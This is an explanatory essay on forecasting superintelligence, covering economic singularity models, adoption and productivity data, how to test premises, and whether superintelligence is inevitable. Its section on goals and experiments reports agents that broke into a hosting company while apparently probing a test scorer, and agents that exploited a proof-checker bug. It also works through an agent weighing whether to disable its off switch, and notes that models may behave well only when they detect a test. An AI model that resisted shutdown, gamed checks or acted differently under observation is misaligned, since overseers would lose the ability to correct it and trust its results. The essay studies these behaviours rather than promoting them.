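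On the demand side, a simple model economy makes only handicrafts and information, which gets cheaper every year. Total consumption eventually grows about as fast as the information sector if people spend a growing share of their income on information, but only about as fast as the handicraft sector if that share grows instead. The second case is known as Baumol's cost disease. Nordhaus examined 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929 and found that those with the fastest-falling prices took a slightly declining share of spending, which reduced growth by only about 0.1% a year. Even a shift toward those categories could not produce a singularity, because it would only raise total growth to that of the fastest-growing sector.

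The supply side allows much faster growth. In Nordhaus's model, output is

*Y* = *F*(*AK*, *L*),

where *L* is labour and *K* is information capital, such as computers and software. *A* is the productivity of that capital, which grows at a constant rate *h*. People invest a fraction *s* of output in new capital each year, and a fraction δ of the existing capital wears out.

The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, the same kind of quantity that Whitfill and Wu estimated for computing power and research staff. If it is below 1, scarce labour holds everything back, and output per person eventually stops growing. If it is exactly 1, growth is steady. If it is above 1, production comes to depend almost entirely on capital. Output is then roughly *cAK*, where *c* is a constant, and it grows at the rate

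*h* + *scA* − δ.

Since *A* grows exponentially, the growth rate rises without limit. This mechanism does not require machines that improve themselves. As Robin Hanson points out in *Failed Singularity Model*, growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. Evidence against a software-driven intelligence explosion would therefore not rule out explosive economic growth.

Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed workforce, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital productivity growing at 10% a year. Growth went "off the charts" after about 70 years. It passed 20% a year, his threshold for a singularity, when capital's share of national income passed 80%. Wages also rose sharply, even though workers' share of national income shrank toward zero.

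The date is very sensitive to the elasticity, σ. In a common version of the model, the ratio of capital income to labour income rises in proportion to (*AK*/*L*)^((σ−1)/σ). Capital's share goes from 40% to 80% when that ratio rises sixfold. If σ is 1.25, effective capital per worker must grow 7,776-fold (6⁵), which takes 64 years at 15% a year. If σ is 2, it must grow only 36-fold, which takes 26 years at the same rate.

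### Six tests and a rerun

Nordhaus derived six signs of an approaching singularity and looked for them in American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015. He hoped the tests would let people keep "a running scoreboard". The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now keeps one in *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), which retains three of his indicators and adds nine.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's result, July 2026 |
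|---|---|---|
| The elasticity between capital and labour is above 1 | Ambiguous, close to 1 | Dropped as hard to measure regularly |
| Productivity growth rises | Failed | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income rises | Passed, but slowly | "Strong evidence" |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Failed | Dropped because the expected direction is unclear |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Passed, but slowly | One measure "strong", two "mild" |
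| Productivity gains are larger than official figures show | Failed | Dropped for lack of regular data |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, and his best evidence was the productivity data. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014. Capital's share of income had risen by about half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that pace it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Nordhaus warned that some of the rise might come from housing or measurement errors.

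The long extrapolations are the weakest part of the paper, because they assume that information capital will keep growing at roughly its past pace. In the example with σ at 1.25, the wait would fall from 64 years to 22 if effective capital grew 50% a year instead of 15%. A slow trend in 2015 was good evidence that no singularity was under way, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the century.

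Nordhaus's last test is especially useful because it checks the argument, made by Google's chief economist Hal Varian, that official figures missed an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley. Nordhaus reasoned that if statisticians were underestimating improvements in computers and software, the industries that use them would seem to produce more and more from the same inputs. He found no broad rise of this kind. The economist Michael Spence has since made a stronger version of Varian's claim. According to *Now you see it, now you don't* (Khanna, 2026), Spence thinks the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in statistics. Unless someone proposes a similar indirect test, no economic data could count against that claim. Spence also thinks AI could widen wealth inequality, which is easier to check.

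An auxiliary assumption can reverse the prediction in the test of capital relative to output. Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise, while the Stanford group expects it to fall eventually because each unit of capital would produce more. Nordhaus's equations allow both outcomes. On the way to a singularity, capital measured by what it can do, *AK*, rises relative to output, but *K* alone eventually falls. The prediction therefore depends on how fully statisticians adjust capital for quality, and the Stanford group was right to drop it.

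In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated six of its 12 indicators neutral, four as mild evidence of transformation and two as strong evidence. It saw "no decisive evidence" overall. The only change from the June edition was the rating for real interest rates, which moved from neutral to mild.

The group rates each indicator by a fixed rule. It fits a trend to data from before 2020, usually starting in 1997, and simulates what would have followed if the trend had gone flat in 2010. It then compares the latest one-year average with the simulations. A result at or above the 80th percentile counts as mild evidence, and one at or above the 95th as strong. An indicator that had stayed flat would reach one of these ratings about one time in five, so two or three of 12 would do so by chance. Six of the 12 reached one, but several of the indicators overlap.

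The rule also counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence, as the group intended. Capital's share of income gets a "strong" rating because it is still rising, but it was already rising when Nordhaus checked it, before modern language models existed. The current rise may have the same cause as the earlier one, so the likelihood ratio is probably close to 1. Output growth, total factor productivity and labour productivity would most clearly distinguish a transformation from ordinary growth, and all three are rated neutral.

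Heavy investment raises the share of information capital whether or not it pays off. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter report that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital in 2025 and that forecasters expected roughly twice as much in 2026. They calculate that this growth in investment makes sense if companies see a chance of a boom that multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. Their result is evidence of what the companies expect, but those expectations could be wrong.

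### Slow diffusion or explosive growth

The best-known case for a slow transformation is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and spreading those products through the economy. Laboratories control the first step, but the last depends on companies reorganising their work, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades. Similarly, factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them. Safety requirements and regulation slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

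One reply is that AI doesn't require a new building and might help a company reorganise. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the economist Anton Korinek says that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them only a few years. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed the accompanying statement, so many experts take a fast transformation seriously, but the statement says only that one could happen.

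*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which Korinek co-wrote, extends the analysis of research returns from AI software to the whole economy. Its model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one field makes research in others more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than diminishing returns.

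For example, suppose that a 1% improvement in technology leads to a further 0.6% through the technological loop and 0.5% through the economic one. With either loop alone, each round of improvement would be smaller than the last. Together they turn 1% into 1.1%, so each round is larger. In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and just 5% of tasks in other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

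*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, in World Commerce Review, gives an even lower threshold. If automation spreads evenly across all sectors, automating only 13% of tasks would be enough for explosive growth. The paper finds that automating hardware research matters most because diminishing returns have been much weaker there than in other sectors.

The 13% threshold can't hold if every job needs all its tasks in fixed proportions and automation stops at 13%. The same amount of labour could then produce at most 1/0.87, or about 1.15, times as much, by the same bottleneck arithmetic that applies to AI research. Davidson and colleagues say bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. Their dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor is therefore largely about how fast automation will spread, which is an assumption in their model.

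In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) emphasises the tasks that still need humans, which he calls weak links. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He expects large gains only after AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, which is very preliminary work, Jones and Tonetti (2026) find that the productivity of capital has grown at least five percentage points a year faster than labour and general productivity combined. Automation therefore brings large gains by replacing slowly improving workers with rapidly improving machines, but weak links limit how quickly the whole economy benefits.

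Slow automation and explosive growth can also occur together. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model an economy in which data from automated tasks help to automate others. The share of tasks left to people declines only as a power of time. If it fell in proportion to 1/*t*, for example, halving it would take ten years from year 10 but twenty years from year 20. Yet once capital accumulates alongside the data, output becomes infinite in finite time while long-run wages stagnate. Wages soar in Nordhaus's model, so wage growth isn't a reliable sign of whether an economic singularity is approaching.

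### What the two sides should expect by 2030

Narayanan and Kapoor expect change over decades but don't commit to a growth rate for 2030. Davidson and colleagues give a period of six years, but it starts from a level of automation nobody has reached. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives both growth rates and dates, in three scenarios for the American economy between 2026 and 2030.

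In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual GDP growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. This is about what someone who considers AI a normal technology should expect. In the substantial scenario, GDP rises by 8% and cognitive employment falls by 4%, which would be a serious disruption but not explosive growth. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP grows by 15% a year, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Someone who expects explosive growth this decade should expect figures close to these.

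The Anthropic Institute published the paper, which doesn't present any scenario as its forecast. The numbers are still useful because the modest and extreme scenarios differ too much for ordinary errors in economic statistics to hide the gap, and they would diverge before 2030. A 15-point fall in labour's share over four years would average 3.75 points a year, about eight times as fast as capital's share was rising in Nordhaus's data.

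### Adoption, output and jobs in 2026

*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American companies using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census question. If the odds that a company uses AI keep rising at this rate, 90% of companies will use it about nine years from now. That is sooner than "decades" might suggest, but these figures count a company that uses AI to write a few emails the same as one that has reorganized around it.

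AI use looks much lower when measured by share of work hours. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that generative AI was involved in 5.7% of American work hours by mid-2025, up from 4.1% in late 2024. If AI made people a third more productive in those hours, total output would see a one-time rise of about 1.9%. Both sides should therefore have expected weak effects on national productivity in 2025. Newer surveys disagree on whether use is rising or falling. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* lists one that found falling use of generative AI at work and two that found it rising towards 50% of workers.

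In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect of AI on their earnings stayed at 37%. This fits the view that adopting AI is easier than reorganising around it. But the survey measured only whether there was any effect, so the share would stay flat even if the same companies gained ten times as much as before.

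Software is a better test because AI is already very good at writing code. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. If writing code had been the only obstacle, releases should have risen much more. The obvious explanation is that people still had to decide what to build, check the code and persuade users to try it, which are weak links in Jones's sense. Of these figures, the study's are the clearest evidence for slow diffusion, because software has few physical or regulatory barriers.

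The employment data are harder to interpret. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. AI may be replacing the routine work that employers used to give beginners, but the timing makes this less certain. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn* cites an earlier study by several American universities, which found that the decline for programmers and writers began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. It also reports that the Yale Budget Lab had so far found no AI-driven changes in the labour market.

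Even if AI caused the whole gap, that would be consistent with both positions. Earlier technologies also eliminated particular jobs while the economy grew at its usual pace. Explosive growth would require AI to raise output across the economy, but a company can hire fewer beginners without producing more.

The best evidence for a faster change is national productivity growth. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated it at about 2.7% for 2025, nearly double the average of the previous ten years (The Decoder, *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*). Another economist, Stephen Brown, saw a large contribution from AI because output in information and communication technology had risen while employment there fell (Fortune, 2026).

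Brynjolfsson directs the Stanford lab whose tracker rated labour productivity neutral in July. The two findings are compatible, because a good year can still fall within the range of earlier variation. American productivity also grew quickly in the late 1990s, when the tracker's data begin. A rate of 2.7% is higher than the modest scenario implies, but much closer to ordinary growth than to 15%. The Decoder notes that Brynjolfsson also co-founded an AI consulting firm, which is a reason to give more weight to the tracker's fixed rule.

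### Telling a lag from an excuse

Brynjolfsson explains the timing with a *productivity J-curve*. When companies adopt a major technology, they first spend time and money on training and reorganisation, which produce little measurable output, and they benefit later. If he is right, productivity figures would be weak in the early years of a transformation, so weak figures in 2026 would not refute one. But people can use the J-curve to excuse any disappointing result, in any year, unless someone specifies how long the early part of the curve should last.

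A forecaster can avoid both errors by stating in advance how long the lag might be. Suppose someone gives a 50% probability to a transformation starting within ten years, with each year equally likely, and 50% to no transformation at all.

- After four years without one, the first possibility has 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 left and the second still has 0.50. The chance of a transformation falls to 0.30 / 0.80, or about 38%.
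- After eight years, it is 0.10 / 0.60, or about 17%.
- After ten years, it is zero.

Each quiet year is evidence against the forecast, but the forecast isn't refuted until its deadline passes. If the forecaster had allowed forty years instead of ten, four quiet years would have lowered the 50% probability only to about 47%. The same quiet years should therefore barely change the confidence of someone who expects diffusion over decades, but substantially lower that of someone who expects a transformation by 2030. A forecaster who misses the 2030 deadline and then switches to forty years should not keep their old confidence.

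The six years in Davidson and colleagues' simulation begin when AI does all software research. People are still involved in that research at the leading companies, so ordinary economic growth in 2026 can't refute the model. To make the prediction fairly testable, forecasters would need to specify which measure shows that software research is fully automated. They would then count the six years from that point rather than from a calendar date, because full automation might arrive late.

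For example, a forecaster could predict that American labour productivity will grow by at least 5% a year on average in 2029 and 2030 if, by the end of 2027, AI can complete most desk tasks to a professional standard in independent tests. If AI fails those tests, the prediction about the economy remains untested. If AI passes them and productivity grows by 2% a year, the prediction has failed, even if the forecaster says afterwards that companies needed more time.

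People who expect slow diffusion also need a deadline, since they could dismiss each rise in adoption as shallow use. They could name a share of work hours, or a rate of productivity growth, that would change their minds if the economy reached it before 2030. The software figures allow an earlier check because programmers usually release new code within months. If the gap between coding and releases is only a lag, most of it should close by 2028.

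## Handling premises that cannot be tested yet

Setting a deadline works for a claim about productivity because statisticians will publish the figures when the date arrives. But some premises about superintelligence can only be settled by observations that nobody can make yet, for three different reasons.

- *The system doesn't exist.* Nobody can examine a superintelligence to find out how capable it is or what goals it has.
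- *The disagreement is about a concept.* Two people can agree about everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it really thinks.
- *The wording rules out failure.* Undated claims, such as that superintelligence "will come eventually", have this fault.

If no outcome could contradict a claim, rewording it can make it testable. In a conceptual dispute, it helps to separate the concept from any predictions mixed up with it. Only premises about systems that do not exist yet require indirect evidence, and they cause most of the difficulty.

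### "It will come eventually"

Suppose one forecaster gives superintelligence a 3% chance of arriving in any year, if it hasn't arrived already, and another gives it 0.3%. If these chances never change, both forecasters should be practically certain that it will arrive eventually. But the first should give it a 53% chance of arriving within 25 years, and the second only 7%. Asking for a yearly chance reveals this disagreement, which asking only whether superintelligence will eventually arrive would miss. It also makes the disagreement testable, though slowly, since 25 years without superintelligence would be about twice as probable if the lower figure is right.

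Sceptics make the same mistake if they say that no machine will ever be truly creative and then classify everything a machine produces as imitation. A fair version of their claim has to define creativity in advance. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished exploring an existing way of thinking from creating a new one. Years later, in 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo surprised expert commentators with an original move against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Genewein and colleagues count that move as exploration, because people had supplied the game, and they reserve Boden's highest level for ideas such as relativity. This standard is demanding, but a machine could meet it.

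Hutter argues that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable. If a simulated world and all its inhabitants sped up at the same rate, the inhabitants would notice nothing. People outside would soon be unable to follow events and might see only noise, because perfectly compressed information looks random. Nobody could test for an explosion that left no trace at all, but it would also make no difference to anyone outside. Forecasters who expect new technologies or a transformed economy are predicting observable effects, and they can specify what those effects are.

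### Whether a machine really thinks

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person follows the rules to produce answers that a native speaker would accept, still without understanding any Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand anything merely because it runs the right program.

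No test of behaviour can settle whether the Chinese room understands Chinese, because the room already gives the right answers. Some philosophers argue that the whole system, including the person and the rules, does understand it. Most forecasts don't depend on whether machines understand. If a machine designs a faster chip, the chip is faster whether or not the machine understood the design. The dispute matters more for other questions, such as whether it would be wrong to switch the machine off.

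According to Fisher and Severini, Searle and the philosopher Colin McGinn raise the stronger objection that some feature of biology may make non-biological intelligence impossible. This could mean that a machine might do all of a scientist's work and still not count as intelligent, which would not affect the forecasts. It could also mean that a machine could never do that work, which is an empirical prediction, and each new kind of work that machines master is evidence against it.

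Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed an objection that does make such a prediction. He argues that computation alone can't discover basic new concepts, because that requires an agent with experiences to connect symbols to the physical world. If he is right, AI systems trained on human writing may never get beyond human concepts, a limit that Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. They think a modern model trained on the same amount of text, but with only the science known before Newton, would be highly unlikely to arrive at general relativity. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested a similar test using only what Einstein knew in the early 1900s.

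Researchers could try a smaller version by training a model only on texts from before a known discovery. If the model made the discovery, that would be strong evidence against the barrier, provided that no later texts had leaked into its training data. A failure would be weaker evidence for the barrier, because much less text exists from before 1900 than today's models train on.

### How much room there is above the human level

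Human brains are the best evidence that human-level cognition is physically possible, since they achieve it with ordinary matter. To conclude that computers can do the same, one also has to assume that a computer could in principle calculate whatever a brain does. Hutter states this assumption openly, while the physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that consciousness may involve physics that no computer can calculate.

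Brains give no direct evidence about intelligence above the human level. Hutter observes that people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, and he sees no good argument that humans are close to the top of the scale. He doubts that people are already nearly as good at achieving their goals as anything could be, but he can't rule it out.

Machines play both chess and Go better than any person, so human skill is not the upper limit in either game. Both games have exact rules, a clear winner and unlimited opportunities to practise. Mathematics has some of the same advantages, because software can check a formal proof. Genewein and colleagues list several AI results in mathematics from 2026, including hundreds of manuscripts generated in a single batch, many with proofs that software can check. These results extend the evidence from games to research, but only to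 research in which software can check whether an answer is correct.

Many fields don't provide such clear feedback. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau in which chess masters, test pilots and weather forecasters perform well, while stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts perform badly. How far performance could rise above human level depends on why people do badly. If they seldom learn whether they were right, a better learner could improve greatly, but if events are unpredictable, greater intelligence would hardly help.

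Political forecasting seems to involve both. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued that nobody can make good long-term political forecasts, because small accidents can change history. The twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Yet in a forecasting tournament with questions about the coming months, the best participants were more accurate than professional analysts who had classified information. They also predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. The analysts' forecasts could evidently have been better, but since the winners were human too, the tournament doesn't show how much more accurate than the best people a forecaster could be.

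Unpredictability can still severely limit what a superintelligence could forecast. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measurements a thousand times more precise would then extend useful forecasts by only about twenty days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. A superintelligence with far better instruments could beat today's forecasters and still be unable to predict whether it will rain on a particular day next year.

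The physical limits on computation are so distant that we can learn little about practice from them. In the 1960s the physicist Hans Bremermann calculated that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 10⁵⁰ bits a second. Hutter cites estimates that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. Bits and operations are different units, but that can't account for a gap of more than thirty orders of magnitude. Physics therefore allows far more computation, but not necessarily more intelligence, because some problems benefit little from extra computation. A program that has to check every combination of *n* yes-or-no choices has 2ⁿ combinations to check, so a computer a million times faster can handle only about twenty more choices in the same time.

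Good approximations often need much less computation than perfect answers, which makes even this limit less important. Perfect chess would require an impossibly long search, but programs play superbly with much shorter ones. Genewein and colleagues point out that, for many problems, we may only be able to learn how good an approximation can be by finding it and running it. They conclude that the known limits don't determine whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a human brain.

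The amount of room for improvement, like the speed of progress, depends on how one measures it. Hutter imagines scoring chess programs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play. An improvement from 0.99 to 0.999 is less than 1% on this scale. One could equally use the scale 1/(1 − *I*), where *I* is the original score, and the same improvement would be tenfold, from 100 to 1,000. Hutter finds the original scale more natural but adds that a tiny advantage can decide who wins a contest. Two people who agree about a machine's abilities could therefore disagree about whether it is slightly or vastly above the human level.

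Individual ability may not be the main limit, since developers can run many copies of an AI system. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop near the human level if we count what large groups of systems could do together. They leave open which tasks such groups would be good at. Hutter is more cautious and sees no clear connection between how many individuals take part in a decision and how good it is.

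It is very unlikely that humans happen to have reached the highest achievable level of intelligence. But the evidence is consistent both with a superintelligence somewhat better than the best experts and with one incomprehensibly better. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) examine the distance to physical limits in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, but they call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions.

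### What goals a superintelligence would have

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, with some caveats, almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. If he is right, a very intelligent machine might not be wise or kind, although people sometimes assume it would be.

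A chess program, for example, searches through possible moves and chooses those that a scoring rule rates highest. If a programmer reverses the rule, the same search finds effective ways to lose. Similarly, AIXI, the ideal agent that maximises Legg and Hutter's score, can learn and plan with any reward that a computer could calculate. There are exceptions, such as a goal too complicated for a simple system to represent. Philosophers who believe that anyone who fully understands morality will act on it would reject the thesis.

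The orthogonality thesis is a conceptual claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Even if it is true, it doesn't make any particular combination likely. The goals of a real AI system depend on how developers build and train it, so researchers need experiments to find out which kinds of goals training tends to produce.

A second thesis, *instrumental convergence*, holds that agents with very different final goals would adopt many of the same means. A machine with the goal of proving theorems and one with the goal of running trains on time would both benefit from more computers, and neither could achieve its goal after someone switched it off. Genewein and colleagues list acquiring resources, saving time and avoiding shutdown as the main examples.

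Suppose an agent cares only about finishing its task, and there is a 10% chance that its owners will switch it off first. It could try to disable the switch, but if the attempt fails, they will certainly switch it off. If it leaves the switch alone, it has a 90% chance of staying on, so it should try to disable the switch only if the attempt has more than a 90% chance of success. Two agents with the same goal should therefore act differently if one would succeed half the time and the other 95% of the time, because only the second improves its chances by trying.

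The result depends on the agent caring about nothing but the task. If it also wanted to obey its owners, it would count disabling the switch as a failure. Some goals don't favour survival. Hutter suggests that even AIXI would probably destroy itself if its upbringing led it to expect the greatest reward after death. Genewein and colleagues describe an agent that seeks only knowledge. It would tend to avoid irreversible changes, and to cooperate because sharing knowledge doesn't use it up. The empirical claim is therefore that the systems people build will have goals for which power and survival are useful, and few other goals that restrain them.

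Competition could produce a similar result even if AI systems did not reason about the means to their goals. Hutter expects that if many systems competed for limited computing power, those that pursued it hardest would tend to get it and spread, whatever goals the first systems had. This also assumes that nobody controls which systems spread.

A superintelligence might not pursue goals of its own, because developers could build an "oracle" that only answers questions. Genewein and colleagues warn that even a system rewarded only for accurate predictions would have some incentive to make people's behaviour more predictable. They also expect companies to prefer autonomous agents, because human supervision is slow and expensive.

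### What experiments on present models can show

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. Instrumental convergence predicts this kind of behaviour as a means to an assigned end. However, training that rewards high scores could also produce a habit of attacking the scorer, without any general desire for power. The incident shows that present systems can take drastic and unrequested steps, but it is weaker evidence about why they do so.

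Agents in the same situation can also behave differently. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues, in which agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly, but several agents reported the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. All the agents faced the same temptation to cheat, so a theory that considers only the usefulness of cheating can't explain the difference.

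Experiments like these can show that a behaviour occurs, measure how often, and test whether a change in training reduces it. They are much less informative when a model behaves well. In the example of the switch, the weaker agent would pass every test and provide no warning about the stronger one. A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Good behaviour is then about equally probable whether the model's goals are good or bad, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

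Even many tests without a failure leave some risk. If a model never sabotages its work in 1,000 independent trials, its true sabotage rate under those conditions is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If it handled a million similar tasks a day, it could still sabotage up to about 3,000 of them. This limit applies only to the model and conditions tested, not to a more capable successor.

Testing a series of models is more useful than testing one, because it can show how power-seeking changes with capability. If unrequested power-seeking became rarer over several generations, even as models became more capable of succeeding at it, that would be evidence against the view that it emerges as capability grows. The trend could still change above the human level.

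### Proof and degrees of evidence

Fisher and Severini argue more broadly that the debate about AI's future depends on three questions whose answers are "not liable to scientific proof": whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead people can sensibly predict technology, and whether innovation will speed up, continue steadily or stagnate.

Fisher and Severini are right that the answers cannot be proved, but neither can any general scientific theory. For much of each question, evidence can still make one answer more probable than another. Evaluators can compare machines with people task by task, even if Searle's question stays open. Forecasters' records can show how quickly accuracy declines as predictions reach further ahead. On the third question, Fisher and Severini compare how fast bottlenecks grow with how fast the innovations that overcome them grow,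 which is close to what economists estimate with *r*. They use this kind of evidence themselves when they cite a finding that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

Fisher and Severini's argument is stronger as an explanation of why experts disagree. Suppose one reader starts out 80% confident in a premise and another 20%. After an observation with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, they would be at 86% and 27%, almost as far apart as before. An observation with a ratio of 100 would bring them to more than 99% and about 96%. Most evidence about superintelligence is weak, so people's starting assumptions still largely determine their conclusions. Better evidence could change that, and Fisher and Severini allow that a weaker, probabilistic argument for a transformation is not impossible.

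### A procedure for untested premises

Anyone who wants to assign a probability to an untested premise can work through four steps:

1. Name the nearest consequence that someone could test.
2. State the gap between that consequence and the real claim.
3. Give a range of probabilities instead of a single figure.
4. Say in advance which results would move the range, and in which direction.

The premise that AI can far exceed the best people in scientific research as a whole cannot be tested yet. One testable consequence is that AI will far exceed them in fields where a program can check the answers. Confirming this would not establish the premise, because much of science also requires slow experiments and judgement about which questions are worth asking.

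Suppose a reader is 90% confident that the testable consequence holds. The reader gives the full premise a 50% to 90% chance of being true if the consequence holds, and a 10% to 20% chance if it fails. The premise's overall chance of being true is then between 46% (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1) and 83% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2).

If new results made the testable consequence certain, the range would change only to 50% to 90%. More successes in mathematics would hardly reduce this reader's uncertainty, because most of it comes from the gap. A better test would be whether biologists learn more from experiments that AI chooses than from those the best human teams choose.

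The table applies the same steps to three other premises, leaving the range to the reader.

| Premise | Nearest testable consequence | Gap | What would move the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can form basic new concepts | A model trained only on older texts makes a later discovery | Older texts may contain hints that a truly new problem lacks | Up if several models succeed without leaks; down if models keep failing with ample data |
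| Superintelligent agents would resist shutdown | Models interfere with shutdown more often as they become more capable | A superintelligence would have options that no tested model has | Up if interference grows despite training against it; down if it stays rare when it is easy and models can't tell that it is a test |
| Groups of AI systems can outperform any human organisation | Groups of agents outperform a single agent that uses the same computing power | Coordination may fail in much larger groups | Up if the advantage grows with the size of the group; down if it soon levels off |

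If a forecaster can't name any result that would change their estimated range, the premise is as untestable as "it will come eventually" and needs rewording before it can be tested.

### What high stakes can justify

It may still be worth preparing for the possibility that an uncertain premise is true. Suppose a disaster would do 1,000 units of damage, and spending 2 units on preparation would reduce that damage by 10%. If *p* is the probability of the disaster, preparation is worthwhile when *p* × 0.1 × 1,000 is more than 2, which means *p* is above 2%. Someone who thinks the disaster has a 5% chance of happening should prepare for it, even though they expect it not to happen. Homeowners reason the same way when they insure against fire.

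If the loss from the disaster would be 2,000 units instead, the threshold falls to 1%, but the disaster's probability stays the same. High stakes can therefore justify acting on a small probability, but not believing that the probability is larger.

Showing that something can't be ruled out doesn't establish how likely it is. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* concludes that AI systems becoming dominant within days or weeks remains plausible, partly because nobody has established a meaningful minimum time for reaching superhuman ability. That possibility is worth planning for, since people would have little time to respond once it began. But the lack of a known minimum is compatible with a probability of 30% or of 0.1%.

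Reasoning from stakes breaks down if one treats the possible loss as unlimited. Even the tiniest probability of that loss would then justify any precaution, and an equally large possible loss from taking the precaution would justify doing the opposite. A fair calculation also includes the downsides of acting. Genewein and colleagues report the argument that slowing AI down could delay advances in medicine and climate science. They also recommend tracking how far AI has automated AI research, which they consider a relatively modest measure with potentially disproportionate benefits. Such tracking would be useful whether progress turned out fast or slow.

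A range of probabilities is often precise enough for a decision. If preparing is justified at any probability above 2%, a reader whose range runs from 5% to 40% should prepare now, because the whole range is above that threshold. A reader whose range runs from 0.5% to 5% has a reason to pay for research that would narrow it.

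## Judging the claim that the outcome is inevitable

Precautions make sense only if they can change what happens. People who call superintelligence inevitable believe that decisions may affect how it arrives but not whether it does. This claim is much stronger than saying that superintelligence is likely, and it needs a different kind of evidence.

### From possible to inevitable

A forecast of superintelligence can make any of four claims, from weakest to strongest:

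- *Possible:* nothing in physics or logic rules it out.
- *Likely if effort continues:* it will probably arrive if people keep developing AI.
- *Likely:* it will probably arrive, even allowing for the chance that people stop.
- *Inevitable:* it will arrive whatever people choose.

The last two are easy to confuse because both can come with a high probability. Three imaginary forecasters show the difference.

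| Forecaster | Chance if governments let development continue | Chance if they try to halt it | Chance that they let it continue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 2% | 60% | 58% |
| Second | 95% | 2% | 99% | 94% |
| Third | 95% | 94% | 60% | 95% |

The second and third forecasters give almost the same overall chance of superintelligence, but only the third thinks it is close to inevitable. The second thinks that governments could prevent it but almost certainly won't try. Evidence that governments are unwilling to act could persuade the first forecaster to adopt the second's view. To adopt the third's view, the first forecaster would also need evidence that a serious attempt at a halt would fail.

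The six premises behind most forecasts don't provide that evidence. The premise that machines can match human cognition shows at most that superintelligence is possible. Continued improvement, self-acceleration and plenty of room above the human level would make it likely if people keep developing AI, since all three describe what happens during development. The premise that nothing will stop the process removes that condition. But even if all the premises are true, they establish only that superintelligence will arrive, not that it would have arrived whatever people did.

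This distinction holds whether or not people have free will. Even if earlier causes determine every decision, the arrival of superintelligence may still depend on them, just as the damage from a fire depends on whether someone calls the fire brigade.

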